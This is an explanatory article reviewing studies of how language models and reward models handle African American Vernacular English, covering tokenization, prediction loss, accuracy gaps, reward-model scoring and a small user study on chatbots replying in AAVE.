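Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared AAVE texts with their standard English versions, looking for a disadvantage at every stage from splitting the text into fragments to producing the final answer. The comparison is fair only if both versions mean the same thing. A program that measures similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical, gave pairs of tweets 0.92 and unrelated texts 0.41.

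A model reads text in fragments called tokens, and common words usually get a token of their own. "Building" may be one token, while "buildin'" may become three. Yang found that AAVE averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, or about seven more in a hundred-word message. Appalachian and Chicano English also tended to need more, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

Yang tested whether this splitting caused the models' mistakes by making nine models read everything letter by letter. If splitting were the main cause, the accuracy gap between the dialects should have shrunk, but it shrank in four models and widened in five. The way a trained model splits words is therefore not the main cause, although splitting could still have affected what the model learned during training.

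The next measure, prediction loss, is higher when a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. It is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Across nine base models, the loss averaged about 0.56 nats higher for AAVE than for standard text, with individual models between 0.47 and 0.66 higher. A difference of 0.56 means that a model typically gave the correct next token only 57% as much probability in AAVE as in standard text. Some difference is unsurprising if the training data contained much less AAVE.

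Yang then compared gradients. A text's gradient is the list of adjustments to a model's parameters that would make it predict that text better. Two texts have a similarity of 1 if their adjustments are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A maths problem and its AAVE version had a similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard English text had about the same effect as changing its dialect.

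Yang's measurement shows that the form of a text affects the model more than its subject does. Yang concludes that AAVE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but the result doesn't quite show that, because it doesn't measure how much the model would learn from either one. The gradient reflects every word of the problem, not just the step that leads to the answer, so two texts with different spelling and grammar will produce different gradients even if the reasoning is the same.

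The differences in accuracy are easier to interpret. Yang gave models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both dialects. The table shows the percentage the models got right when reasoning step by step.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 |
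| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers rose by about three points, from 8.9% to 12.0%, which is about a third more mistakes. The gap also varied by task. Llama 8B lost 11 points in mathematics, while Qwen 8B did better at planning in AAVE.

In a separate comparison of nine smaller open models, AAVE reduced accuracy by 3.09 points. Typing errors, odd capital letters and translation into other languages reduced it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. Unfamiliar spelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss. The models may have misunderstood some of the grammar, such as the habitual "be".

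Yang describes the disadvantage as building up at every stage, but the study trained no models, so it cannot locate the cause. Tokens, nats and test scores are different units, so nobody can add them up to see which stage contributes most. All the models in the table had been through the later stages of training, so those stages had not closed the gap. Without results for the same models before preference tuning, we cannot tell whether tuning narrowed or widened it.

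### Why the reward-model studies disagree

Yang also tested ten reward models and found no general penalty for AAVE. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem twice, once with the question in standard English and once with it in AAVE. Scores based only on meaning would be identical, but eight of the ten models gave different scores. The effects were small, and their direction changed with the task. On average, scores were higher after standard English questions in programming and after AAVE questions in logic and planning, with no clear difference in mathematics.

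Even two reward models from the same research institute, Ai2, disagreed. The one built on a base version of Llama favoured standard English, while the one built on the chat version favoured AAVE. Yang's reward models also scored fragments of text as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" They gave higher scores to fragments found only in dialect text, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to fragments found only in standard text, such as "Calculate". Neither "lil" nor "Calculate" is a sensible answer, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models favour AAVE.

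These findings seem to contradict those of Mire and colleagues, who found a consistent preference for standard English. But Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the reply, while Yang changed only the dialect of the question.

That difference matters because preference tuning uses only the gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Suppose a right answer scores 3 and a wrong one scores 1 when the question is in standard English. If asking it in AAVE lowers both scores by 0.4, the gap is still 2, and training favours the right answer just as strongly. Yang scored only the right answers, so the shifts could be harmless. The errors that Mire and colleagues found are more worrying, because the wrong reply scored higher than the right one.

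Chatbots mostly answer in standard English, so developers need to know how well a reward model chooses between two standard English replies to a question in AAVE. This is still untested. Mire and colleagues measured accuracy only when the replies were also in AAVE, and Yang never compared a better reply with a worse one.

It is also unclear how much of a reward model's bias reaches the chatbot. OffsetBias, one of the 17 reward models Mire and colleagues tested, was five points less accurate on AAVE and clearly preferred replies in standard English. Yet Llama 3's covert stereotypes barely changed when Barnhart and colleagues used OffsetBias for reinforcement learning. They did not test whether the chatbot had become less helpful to AAVE speakers or less willing to write in AAVE, which are the effects one would expect from OffsetBias's scores.

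### Should a chatbot answer in AAVE?

A reward model that scores standard English replies higher may match what some AAVE speakers want. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students who speak AAVE in daily life to rate chatbots in five roles, including teacher, health adviser and companion. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama rewrote the chatbot's lines with light, medium or heavy AAVE, and the students compared these with a standard English version.

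The students rated the standard version best for trustworthiness, warmth and suitability for the role. Light AAVE came close, and heavy AAVE did worst. When a pupil in one conversation says they are struggling in maths, the standard-leaning replies offer to go through the work together, while Claude's heavy AAVE version begins "Look here baby, lemme peep what you been doin". Several students said the chatbots sounded like young Black men, although the instructions specified a middle-aged woman.

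The low ratings may therefore reflect bad imitation rather than AAVE itself. The instructions for the heavy version called for speech that outsiders would find hard to understand, which encourages exaggeration. The user's lines in the sample conversation are also in standard English, so the chatbot's dialect did not match the user's and may have seemed odd.

The students disagreed a good deal, with agreement on the different qualities ranging from 0.11 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Those who had liked the idea of an AAVE chatbot beforehand gave much better ratings than those who had not. Averages from only 12 students are a poor guide to what AAVE speakers in general want. Finch and colleagues suggest letting each user choose whether the chatbot uses the dialect.

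Understanding AAVE and imitating it are separate aims, and a developer who uses the same ratings to pursue both may achieve neither. A user who asks for help in AAVE needs the chatbot to understand the question, answer it as accurately as it would for anyone else, and draw no conclusions about the user's intelligence. None of that requires the chatbot to write "lemme" or "ain't". Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some AAVE speakers said they were frustrated at having to switch to standard English before a machine would serve them properly. A chatbot that understood AAVE could spare them from switching, even if it replied in standard English.

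Raters could help improve both understanding and style if developers asked about them separately. To improve understanding, AAVE speakers could write questions in their own words and judge whether the replies answered what they meant. Developers could use the speakers' opinions about style to set the chatbot's default voice or offer a choice of voices, without changing the score for a correct answer. Teaching a model to judge speakers fairly is harder this way, because raters would have to see how it treats the same message in AAVE and in standard English.
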